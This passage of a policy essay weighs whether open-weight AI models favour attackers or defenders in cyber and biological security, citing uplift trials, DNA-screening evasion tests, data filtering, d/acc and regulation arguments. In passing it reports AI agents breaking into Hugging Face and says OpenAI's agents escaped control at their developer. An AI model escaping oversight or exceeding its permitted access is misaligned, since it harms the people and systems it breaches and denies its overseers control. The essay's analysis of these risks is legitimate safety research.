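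As far as anyone can tell, open-weight models also contributed little to the surge in recorded flaws. Much of the best-documented searching for flaws used closed models, through Glasswing and a similar OpenAI program called Daybreak. Agents running on models whose weights OpenAI never published carried out the summer's most notorious break-in, at Hugging Face.

Many attackers don't need a new flaw. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 survey of breaches, in which attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 20% of cases, by misusing login details in 22% and by phishing in 16%. The security firm Mandiant put exploited flaws higher, at 33% of the cases where it knew how the attack began. A model that writes a convincing email in fluent Japanese may help a gang as much as one that can exploit a flaw in a browser, and models that could write such emails were free to download long before GLM-5.3.

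### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

In early October, before most of the bad news, the AI researcher and newsletter writer Nathan Lambert reviewed what had followed GLM-5.3's release and saw little sign of harm. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but that they would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends, not a new kind of risk. He also observed that people who warned about open weights had finally made a prediction that could be proved wrong.

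Lambert (2026) returned to the question on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He still largely stands by what he wrote, but says he is nervous about it and admits that he should have defined "fine". He now expects a turbulent and expensive period in which the whole industry changes how it makes software, and he gives more credit to the people who had predicted that. He thinks others exaggerated, including the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster".

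Lambert draws the line between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure actually going down. Through early December, the published evidence mostly showed companies working harder, though the FBI's warning concerned infrastructure. Lambert also rightly notes that the exploit in the Firefox study is only one step. A criminal still has to get people to visit his page, steal something valuable and turn it into money without being caught. A $1,000 attack could break Firefox that autumn, but no wave of Firefox thefts made the news.

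Lambert's argument is weakest where he infers from August what would have happened in April. GLM-5.3 reached the public after defenders had been working with Mythos for almost five months. If they used that time well, their work partly explains the calm he saw in September, and we can infer little from that calm about what would have happened without the head start. Lambert could reply that, by Anthropic's own count, maintainers had marked only 217 flaws as fixed by November, so the head start can't have changed much and the world withstood GLM-5.3 mostly undefended.

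Which of them is right depends on what software was fixed. A few hundred fixes to widely used browsers and operating systems could prevent more harm than thousands of fixes to programs that few people run, and Mozilla and Microsoft made many fixes that VulnCheck's count may leave out. If attackers had been able to download Mythos on April 7, they could have used it to look for the 271 Firefox bugs that Mozilla was able to fix first.

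## Does the defense argument carry over to biological weapons?

Most of the advocates' examples of defense winning come from software. When Mozilla finds a flaw in Firefox, it can send a fix to every user within weeks. Doctors have no way to do the same for the weaknesses that a virus exploits in billions of people. Scientists can learn exactly how a virus works without making anyone safer.

### Why the patch takes so long

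A vaccine is the nearest equivalent to a software patch. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. But Britain didn't authorize the first fully tested vaccine until December, by which time about 1.5 million people had died. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Testing, manufacturing and distribution took nearly all of that time, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only days.

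Delay also does more damage when the harm spreads by itself. If infections double every week, 100 of them become about 100,000 in ten weeks and about 100 million in twenty. Real outbreaks slow down as people avoid each other or become immune, but a delay of a few weeks can still lead to many more infections.

Defenders do have some advantages in biology. An attacker needs physical materials, equipment and weeks of careful work, and he can fail or attract attention at any stage. Few people want to try, because releasing a contagious disease is less profitable than hacking and may kill the attacker's own family. But one success could do enormous harm, so stopping most attempts isn't enough. The danger of an open model depends on whether it gives the few people who want to try something they lack.

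### Better than the experts on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting and colleagues, 2025) consists of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 scored higher than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialties. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* as a reason to find out what such models do for beginners.

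Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments a range of written and computer-based tasks. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading AI models, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. On the virology test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, compared with 22% for experts without AI. Across all the tasks, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper says AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and their accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI as without it.

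AI didn't help on one long virology task for which everyone had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that finding that paper would otherwise have been much of the difficulty. In several other tests, the AI models did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices weren't yet making full use of the models' abilities.

Open models now outscore experts on such tests too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published with the American company's first open-weight model, compares 13 open models. On 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, all 13 scored at least 48%, while the typical expert scored below 31%. On the text questions in an updated Virology Capabilities Test, Beam scored 52% and experts 21%.

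### Novices at the bench

People who know the right answer can still fail at the experiment. Two small laboratory trials in 2025 tried to measure how much AI helps with the practical work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, reports that one trial, by Anthropic, had eight participants and found no evidence that AI helped. The other had ten participants and its results leaned toward AI helping, but the sample was too small to show much.

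The best evidence comes from a much larger trial by the research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI models ran without their usual safety filters. With no instruction, participants attempted separate tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease.

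Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference far too small to mean anything. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

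This result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't show that they gave no help. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, and so few did that the trial lost much of its statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have failed to detect it nearly two times in three. The trial also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which made the work easier than a real attack.

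In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), looks at a task that began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, which made clumsy lab work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also ordered wrong materials, and the notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore up to 41%, not 21%.

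Much of the failure therefore came from bad plans, and the AI models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle vague questions better. They expect a new trial could find a larger effect. Still, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, and better advice might not have helped them. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio warn against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

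Novices are also only one kind of attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, predicts that lone attackers will remain limited by their practical skills, while organized groups can pool skills and equipment and so get more use from the same advice. It also warns against comparing results from written tests directly with laboratory results. A novice who outscores experts on a virology test may still be unable to do a virologist's laboratory work, and the 2025 laboratory trial did not measure what a trained team could do with a 2026 model.

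### Precautions that don't come with the weights

The leading closed companies acted before the large trial produced results. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models because it could no longer rule out that the model crossed its threshold for danger, though it had not established that it did. One reason was a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. The ratio for the weaker Sonnet 4, released under ordinary protections, was 1.70. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

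These companies can relax a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't later add a filter to the copies people have downloaded. That difference remains even if the laboratory trial later showed the companies to be overcautious, as an advocate of open models could say. The companies' evidence came mostly from written work, and nearly 90% of the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards on closed models, though few of them used Opus 4.

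### Attacking your own model first

When OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it assumed that someone would retrain the model for harm, and tried to do so first. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) rewarded the model for success at tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. The retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of biological risk.

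OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also addresses whether the release would advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that gpt-oss might add a little to these capabilities.

This test is much better than checking whether a model refuses dangerous questions, since an attacker can remove the refusals. OpenAI also had better training tools than nearly any attacker would. But the test's result describes what people could do with the model in August 2025. Later training methods, or better software for running the model as an agent, could make the same weights more useful.

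Reflection AI made a similar comparison in 2026 and added human participants. It asked 20 people without a scientific education to spend five hours writing a plan for recreating a known pandemic virus, without doing any laboratory work. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi users, but most of that difference came from one Kimi user who scored 56.

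Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The zeros support this for most people, but the trial had no group without AI, so it couldn't measure how much either model helped. The person who scored 56 also deserves more attention than they get in an average, because the most successful user matters much more than the median one when a weapon could kill millions.

Reflection AI then judged that Beam added no material biological risk to what other open models already posed. OpenAI based its judgment of gpt-oss partly on the same kind of comparison. Both judgments could be right even if the risk grew a great deal between August 2025 and November 2026, because the baseline rises with each release.

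### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance*, first released in August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models did much worse on about 1,200 multiple-choice questions testing knowledge that could contribute to biological threats, but no worse on unrelated subjects.

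They then tried to train the knowledge back in. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats, more than ten times better than safeguards added after training. This is unusually good news for open weights, because the resistance remains in the copy on an attacker's own machine.

Casper told the University of Oxford that the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim goes further than the study does. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model the missing information, as a search tool might, the model could still use it. They also used small models and a written test, so their results don't show how well filtering would work in a model that can infer what it was never taught. Filtering would also deprive legitimate virologists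 of some help.

Few developers have published enough detail for others to judge their filters. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* announcement, the companies that had reported filtering didn't describe their methods or how much data they removed. More than a year later, Reflection AI described general safety filtering for Beam that targeted duplicates, personal data and sexual content. The company left filters for specific harms to future models. Even a perfect filter on one model would do little against an attacker who can download another model that learned what the filter removed.

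### Materials, cures and knowledge

In Meta's August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg expects physical materials to be easier to control than the spread of knowledge. Concentrating effort on materials is sensible because millions of people have good reasons to ask an AI about viruses, while far fewer need to buy the materials for making one. A rule about purchases also works against an attacker who learned from a textbook.

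Controls on materials and limits on knowledge work best together. Suppose that 1,000 people want to make a weapon, that lack of knowledge stops 90% of them, and that controls on materials stop 90% of the rest. Ten get through. If a free model gives all 1,000 the knowledge, 100 get through, unless the controls on materials are tightened to stop 99%. Zuckerberg does want AI companies to keep reducing biological risks in their models, but publishing the weights makes that work easier to undo.

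AI may also weaken the controls on materials. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders, and Reflection AI tested whether AI agents could get dangerous ones past screening software. Other AI models graded the attempts, giving Kimi K3 an average score of 46% and Beam 28%. Nobody ordered any DNA, and the test didn't involve a real supplier's screening, so the scores don't show how often real orders would succeed. Still, they mean that a government relying on such controls would have to keep improving them as models improve.

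Zuckerberg's second proposal is to speed up cures, partly by streamlining how regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration test and approve them. He is right to look beyond discovery, since testing vaccines took up much more of 2020 than designing them did. If infections are doubling every week, introducing a treatment five weeks sooner could mean there are one thirty-second as many cases at the start. But faster approval doesn't build factories or deliver doses to poor countries, and testers need time to find rare side effects, because a vaccine can't be removed once it has been given. These reforms would be worth having even if nobody misused AI, since natural pandemics will keep coming. Their benefits will take years to arrive, though, which is slow compared with the day it can take a model's weights to spread around the world.

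### Decades without a catastrophe

Zuckerberg's best reply to all this is that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, yet this "has rarely become a significant issue". He suggests that the lack of a financial motive may explain why, and asks for humility because there are so few precedents.

The record partly supports him. Anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001 killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory. Many thousands of people have had comparable training, and hardly any have used it to kill. This suggests that very few people want to, and AI that teaches biology to peaceful people won't make them want to kill.

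Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, is harder to fit into this explanation. It had the motive but lacked the ability to make biological weapons work. It tried repeatedly to attack people with biological agents in the early 1990s and failed, before killing more than a dozen with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. If attacks have been rare because the few people who want to carry them out keep getting the biology wrong, a model that corrects their mistakes removes what has prevented more of them.

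Both explanations can be true, and if they are, the number of capable people matters. Suppose one person in a million would use such skills for mass murder. Among 100,000 people with the skills, probably no one would. If AI gave the same skills to 100 million people, about 100 would. The trials so far don't show that AI can do this, but if it did, the past would be a poor guide to the risk.

The lack of a catastrophic attack so far also doesn't show that the risk is small. If the chance of one had been 2% every year, the world would still have had a better than one in three chance of getting through 50 years without one. At that rate, attacks that each killed ten million people would cause an average of 200,000 deaths a year. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, AI developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-enabled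 attack, whether biological, chemical or cyber, as a credible concern.

### Waiting for the first example

Zuckerberg writes that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". People deal with most new dangers this way, which saves them from guarding against things that never happen. This approach works if the first harms are likely to be small.

Let *w* be the yearly rate of small attacks that would serve as a warning, and *c* the yearly rate of catastrophes. If both rates are constant, the chance that a warning comes first is

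*w* / (*w* + *c*)

If there are 1,000 minor break-ins for every catastrophic cyberattack, a minor one will come first and serve as a warning 99.9% of the time. With only nine small biological attacks for every catastrophic one, there's a 10% chance that the catastrophe comes first. Nobody knows the real ratio for biology, and it probably depends on the weapon. A poison, or a disease that doesn't pass between people, harms only the people exposed to it, so waiting for a first attack as a warning may be tolerable, though terrible for the victims. With a contagious disease, the first successful attack could start a pandemic.

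A warning is also useful only if people recognize it and can still act on it. Investigators might not be able to tell that a pathogen had been released deliberately, or that a model on the attacker's own computer had helped. If they could, Meta could hold back its next model and governments could tighten controls on materials, but nobody could recall the weights that had already helped one attacker and might help another. Publishing weights therefore limits the ability to change strategy that Zuckerberg is counting on.

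Supporters of openness have their own reason not to wait for clear evidence of danger. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* warns that such evidence may come only after a major misuse, and that a single incident could turn the public against open models altogether.

Laboratory trials can provide examples without anyone being harmed. A developer could announce in advance that it will withhold a model's weights if novices using the model complete a harmless version of the dangerous work much more often than novices without it. The developer would have to run the trial before release and publish the results. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October without a laboratory trial, publishing some test results but leaving the full evaluation report for later. Reflection AI also released its model without a laboratory trial, but says it is in the early stages of running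 trials for more capable models.

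## Can defense be given the advantage on purpose?

The balance between attack and defense depends partly on what people build. Good air filters slow the spread of any airborne virus, including one that nobody has made yet, so a city that installs them becomes harder to attack. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to shift the balance like this on purpose. He made the case in his essay *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), a month after Andreessen published his manifesto.

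He calls the approach d/acc. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential, where "differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others.

### A more selective accelerationist

Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does great harm. He thinks American drug regulators approve treatments far too slowly, and he calls d/acc a "subspecies of e/acc".

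But he doesn't expect the pursuit of profit to pick the right technologies. The ozone layer is recovering, he argues, because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap because people worried about climate change paid for decades of research. He doesn't credit either to the "techno-capital machine" that accelerationists trust. These examples support him, but they justify less optimism about faster threats. Londoners lived with smog for generations before they cleaned their air, and a released virus or an out-of-control AI might not leave that much time.

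Buterin disagrees with Andreessen most sharply about AI itself. Andreessen says AI is code, while Buterin calls it "a new type of mind" that could overtake ours. He thinks nobody knows how to give an AI a goal of protecting people that would hold up in unexpected situations. He therefore rejects the assumption that alignment is easy, and he thinks people have to work to give defense the advantage.

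He is also uneasy about the accelerationists' enthusiasm for military technology. He says this enthusiasm makes sense only if the country with the best weapons will reliably be on the right side.

### Why not put someone in charge?

A government or a careful company could try to hold dangerous technology and share it only with defenders. Buterin fears that such a gatekeeper might become tyrannical. Emperors could never watch all their subjects, but AI could remove that limit by reading everything a surveillance system collects. In 2023 he ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather let one group have advanced AI ten years early or make everyone wait ten years. Most respondents chose to wait in every poll, whichever group he named. His followers aren't a cross-section of the public, but the result counts against any plan that needs people to trust a gatekeeper.

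He also doubts that the balance of power among many AIs that Zuckerberg hopes for would last. Ethereum is safer when its network runs on several independently written programs, but one of them, Prysm, once had a share of over 70%. The share fell below 45% only because people worked to reduce it. Superintelligent AI would be harder to keep in balance, since the strongest system could improve itself and extend its lead.

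The sequel, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), explains what goes wrong when people drop any part of the idea. If they accelerate without favoring defense, they risk either a catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection and then keeps power. If they centralize defense, the central authority may itself be the danger. If they try to stop technology, anyone who cheats and keeps developing it gains an advantage.

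In November 2026 he used this argument against the AI companies. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) opposes a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander had defended. Under the plan, safety-minded labs would race ahead, pause to make their AI safe when it is close to becoming dangerous, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he expects several labs following this plan would begin to see each other as threats. He would rather combine public access to models with distributed defenses and international oversight.

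### Technologies that favor the defender

Buterin's favorite example of a place that is easy to defend is Switzerland. Its mountains helped it survive among stronger neighbors while leaving most power to its cantons and voters. He wants technology to do for other places what mountains did for the Swiss, and he lists four kinds of defense:

- **Physical:** infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, such as the satellite internet that kept Ukraine connected during the war
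- **Biological:** air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, tests of wastewater for new diseases, and vaccines that any country can make
- **Cyber:** hardened operating systems, browsers that seal off websites from the rest of the computer, and cryptography that lets people prove they are citizens without revealing which citizen
- **Information:** prediction markets, and tools like Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when people with opposing politics agree on them

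He separates cyber defense from information defense by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Nearly everyone would call a thief who empties a bank account an attacker, but people disagree about who is spreading misinformation.

He admits that some technologies can be used for both attack and defense, and a capable AI model is one of them. An air filter can't attack anyone, but the AI assistant that the engineer uses to break into her own network can also break into a stranger's. So a person can accept everything on this list and still oppose publishing a particular model.

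### The restraints Buterin accepts

Of the objections to his 2023 essay, Buterin found the one from AI safety researchers most compelling. They argued that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there isn't time to build all these defenses, so governments also have to slow the dangerous work. In 2023 he had asked whether the public might prefer a ban on extremely advanced AI research, combined with a rule that all permitted models be open source. In 2025 he proposed two more specific measures.

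He would start with legal liability. He prefers to hold users responsible, because they decide what the AI does, but many users couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster, so he would extend liability to the companies that develop and run the models. He also suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment while causing a catastrophe. If a criminal's AI agent hijacked a hospital's servers to attack a power station, the hospital could owe damages. This would give every owner a reason to improve security, but it wouldn't help a hospital that can't afford to replace an old scanner.

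If liability weren't enough, Buterin would add a way to pause industrial AI chips, which would stop working unless three international bodies signed off every week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so no government could exempt its own army. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He sees this as a stopgap because he thinks whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

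The pause would suit an emergency with an out-of-control AI much better than a wave of hacking. It would exempt consumer computers, so a gang could keep using any published model small enough to run on one. It would also shut down most of the AI that defenders rent.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, asked what people can do about misuse if they can't stop capable models from spreading. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and adding safeguards.

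She objects that although the best model costs more to train each year, any level of ability quickly gets cheaper to reach. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip in a couple of years. A government trying to keep that ability from everyone would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear controls were enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium.

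Many supporters of open models end the argument there, and Toner complains that this does nothing about the danger. She proposes that society use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in the best models and its spread to everyone. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can train the staff of power and water companies, plan how to recover from a large cyberattack, screen orders for DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Much of this doesn't require AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments and companies to work on adaptation as well as limiting what models can do.

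Developers can lengthen the buffer by waiting longer before an open release, and researchers can by predicting a capability sooner. If researchers predict a capability three months before it appears, and open models match it six months after it appears, defenders have nine months to prepare. Saxe also wants to concentrate on getting defenders to use AI, but he has less hope for delay. He thinks it would take more cooperation than the United States and China have managed on Taiwan or climate change.

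Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will be enough. Several new threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking, and defenders would then get no buffer. She is also less hopeful about using buffers against loss of control, because people have no experience with machines smarter than themselves. An AI can also escape control at the company that is building it, as OpenAI's agents did, before the buffer has given outsiders time to prepare.

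### Will the defenders be ready first?

A defender-first window is an adaptation buffer that a developer creates deliberately, for defenders it selects. Commey works out how likely such a window is to succeed. Defenders have to put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute for the model, and before the developer releases it to everyone. If defenders finish at rate *m* a year, attackers find substitutes at rate *s*, and public release comes after *T* years, the probability that defenders are ready first is

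*m* / (*m* + *s*) × (1 − exp(−(*m* + *s*)*T*))

The fraction is the defenders' chance of beating the attackers if the developer never releases the model. The part in parentheses is the chance that either side finishes before the release date.

With a six-month window and Commey's illustrative value for *s*, 0.95 a year, defenders who need six months on average (*m* = 2) succeed 52% of the time, and those who need three months (*m* = 4) succeed 74% of the time. The table also covers longer windows and a slower defender, such as a hospital that needs two years.

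| Average time defenders need | Six-month window | One-year window | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 80% | 81% |
| 6 months | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| 2 years | 18% | 26% | 34% |

Defenders who need six months gain more from working twice as fast than from keeping the model private forever. Working faster helps them meet both deadlines, while a longer private period only postpones the release. Even if the model is never released, attackers have a two-in-three chance of finishing before the slow hospital does.

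The value of *s* also matters, and nobody has measured it. The AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open models lag at hacking suggests that attackers who wait for one might need about six months on average. Raising *s* to 2 to match lowers the 52% to 43% and the 74% to 63%. In a more extreme example from Commey, defenders need two years and attackers need three months, so the defenders' chance is at most one in nine, however long the window.

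The formula probably overstates how much short windows help defenders. Z.ai gave selected partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing it. With *s* at 0.95, defenders who need three months on average would have had a 14% chance of finishing in time, because the formula assumes that some of them finish almost immediately. An organization that must test every update for a month would have had no chance. Commey also leaves out fixes that don't work and partners who leak the model. The formula errs in the other direction by ignoring defenders outside the program who find a substitute model on their own.

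### Who pays, and who gets left out

If 1,000 organizations work at the typical defender's speed, each has a 52% chance of being ready, so on average about 480 won't be. Organizations that never receive the model may not even have started. Commey assumes, again for illustration, that a defender-first program has about half the defensive reach of an open release. Maintainers were slow to fix many of the flaws Glasswing found, which suggests that access isn't the only obstacle.

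Many of those maintainers are volunteers, and the large companies that use their software for free can leave others to pay for fixes. Buterin has worked for years on ways to fund such projects, including quadratic funding, which adds money to small donations so that popular support counts for more than wealth. In the basic version, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project that gets $1 from each of 100 people therefore receives $10,000, while one that gets $100 from a single person receives $100. In practice, funding rounds scale these amounts down to fit the budget.

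Buterin admits that the method rewards projects people have heard of, and hardly anyone has heard of the code that other software depends on. In his newer proposal, deep funding, jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a third. He thinks people are better at such comparisons than at judging a project's value to humanity. In a well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. AI models then estimate the remaining comparisons, and each model's influence depends on how well its answers match the jurors'. This might divide a budget fairly, but someone still has to provide the money. Governments can't plan on windfalls like the one that started Buterin's biodefense fund, Balvi, which came from a joke cryptocurrency called Shiba Inu.

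Hospitals and small firms need people as much as money. Neither a free AI model nor the threat of a lawsuit helps a clinic that has nobody to install updates. Toner's proposal to train and support the operators of critical infrastructure would help them more. Vendors could help even more by making updates automatic, because a small firm would then get the protection without hiring anyone.

For poorer countries, the cost of a defense and the right to copy it can matter more than when it was invented. Buterin requires every project Balvi funds to be open source, and hopes for nasal-spray vaccines that countries can manufacture locally. Balvi has also paid for air filtering and monitoring in India and Sri Lanka. But when he surveyed the field in 2025, he found that companies owned the leading projects in most of these areas, including vaccines.

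### Secure code and clean air

In software, the most ambitious defense is formal verification. Programmers state exactly what a program must and must not do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program complies. A better AI model can't find a flaw that the proof rules out. The difficulty has been the amount of labor required. Researchers in Australia needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and finished in 2009.

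AI should make it much easier to prove that software meets its specification. According to Buterin, the field went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, in 2026. But a proof covers only what the programmers thought to specify, and most existing software has no precise specification. Verified code also can't stop an employee from giving a criminal her password.

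Protection against airborne disease needs no such breakthrough, because filters already work. In an outbreak that Buterin imagines in 2042, filters have already reduced the spread, and about 60% of people wear masks or stay home when cheap detectors find the virus. Some invented numbers show why the combination could be enough. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, filters halve that to 1.5, and the people who take precautions prevent 60% of the infections they would otherwise pass on. Each case then leads to

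1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.96

new cases, and the outbreak shrinks. Without filters the figure would be 1.92, and cases would nearly double with each round of infection.

Efforts to clean indoor air have advanced more slowly than the case for them would suggest. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that covid-19 was airborne, and in January 2025 Buterin could report only "growing recognition" of the value of healthy indoor air. AI can write proofs, and a finished proof can be copied for free, but workers have to install filters one building at a time. The building's owner pays for them, while much of the benefit goes to people the visitors would have infected elsewhere. Progress is therefore likely to be faster in software than in biology. But unlike most security software, filters protect visitors who do nothing, and they would recover part of their cost every winter by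 preventing flu.

### Teaching the attacker

Researchers often have to study attacks to build a defense, and publishing what they learn can help attackers. *Random Developer's Shortform* (Random Developer, 2025), a pseudonymous forum post, points out that the custom of publishing software flaws depends on someone being able to fix them, and many weaknesses in the physical world are expensive or impossible to fix. A paper that explained how to make a virus evade existing vaccines might help an attacker years before it led to better vaccines.

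Defenders can avoid much of this problem by choosing what to work on. Engineers can improve an air filter without knowing which virus an attacker would choose, and a browser that isolates websites limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. For the same reason, Toner's examples include drugs and vaccines that work against many viruses. Buterin likewise favors tools that are better for protecting than for destroying, and attackers can learn less from research on such tools.

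Defenders still need some dangerous research. A government deciding how much to spend on filters has to know how bad an attack could be, and somebody has to test a broad vaccine against the viruses it is meant to stop. Researchers can share such results with a small group instead of publishing them, but then someone has to choose the group. This research therefore needs a gatekeeper, though Buterin's distrust of gatekeepers is a good reason to keep few secrets and to let outsiders check how the gatekeeper uses them.

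## Which arguments against regulation survive if attackers have the advantage?

If attackers gain more than defenders whenever someone publishes a capable model, the claim that defense wins is false. Most other arguments against regulation would still survive in some form, because they are about what laws can achieve, what burdens they impose and who enforces them.

Publishing a model could be right even if it makes the world less secure. If a release added $2 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime but saved hospitals, schools and small businesses $10 billion a year, most people would probably accept it, as they accept cars despite the accidents. That reasoning fails for harm society can't recover from, since no saving on software would make up for an engineered pandemic.

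How widely each argument applies depends on what a law regulates. Training rules limit how a lab may build a model, for example by capping computing power. Release rules limit who may publish weights, and usage rules limit what people may do with a model. Disclosure rules make developers tell the government or the public about their safety plans and accidents. Governments can also help hospitals and power companies strengthen their defenses without restricting developers.

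| Argument | Does it need AI that has no goals or is easy to steer? | Does it need defense to win? | What it still counts against if attackers have the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models will spread anyway | No | No | One country's ban on releasing what people can get elsewhere |
| Enforcement would take a police state | No | No | Bans on possessing or running weights |
| Closed models concentrate power | No | No | Licenses and secrecy that leave the best models to a few |
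| Delay costs lives | Yes, or catastrophe must be very unlikely for other reasons | No, if benefits exceed the added harm | Long waits for models without dangerous abilities |
| Existing law is enough | Mostly, because criminal law punishes people who intend harm | Partly, since police must deter attackers or victims must recover | New bans on acts that are already crimes |
| China would take the lead | Yes, because a lead helps only a country that controls its AI | No | Rules that slow only American developers |
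| Defense wins | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

### Models will spread anyway

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The argument that bans are futile is therefore nearly conclusive for Ergo, because a criminal denied it by an American ban could download a better model from China. The argument is much weaker for the best closed models, because a ban on publishing them would keep their capabilities from criminals for about three months, and probably longer for hacking, where open models lag further.

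The argument that models will spread anyway has no force against a duty to report accidents. OpenAI could tell the public how its agents got into Hugging Face, regardless of what Chinese labs were publishing. And if models are bound to spread, it becomes more urgent to help hospitals prepare for attacks.

American export law has run into the same difficulty. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of advanced chips and the weights of some closed models, but it exempted published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to control access to models that stayed on their maker's servers. Khawam writes that Anthropic suddenly needed a license to let any foreigner use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. It couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off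 for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026).

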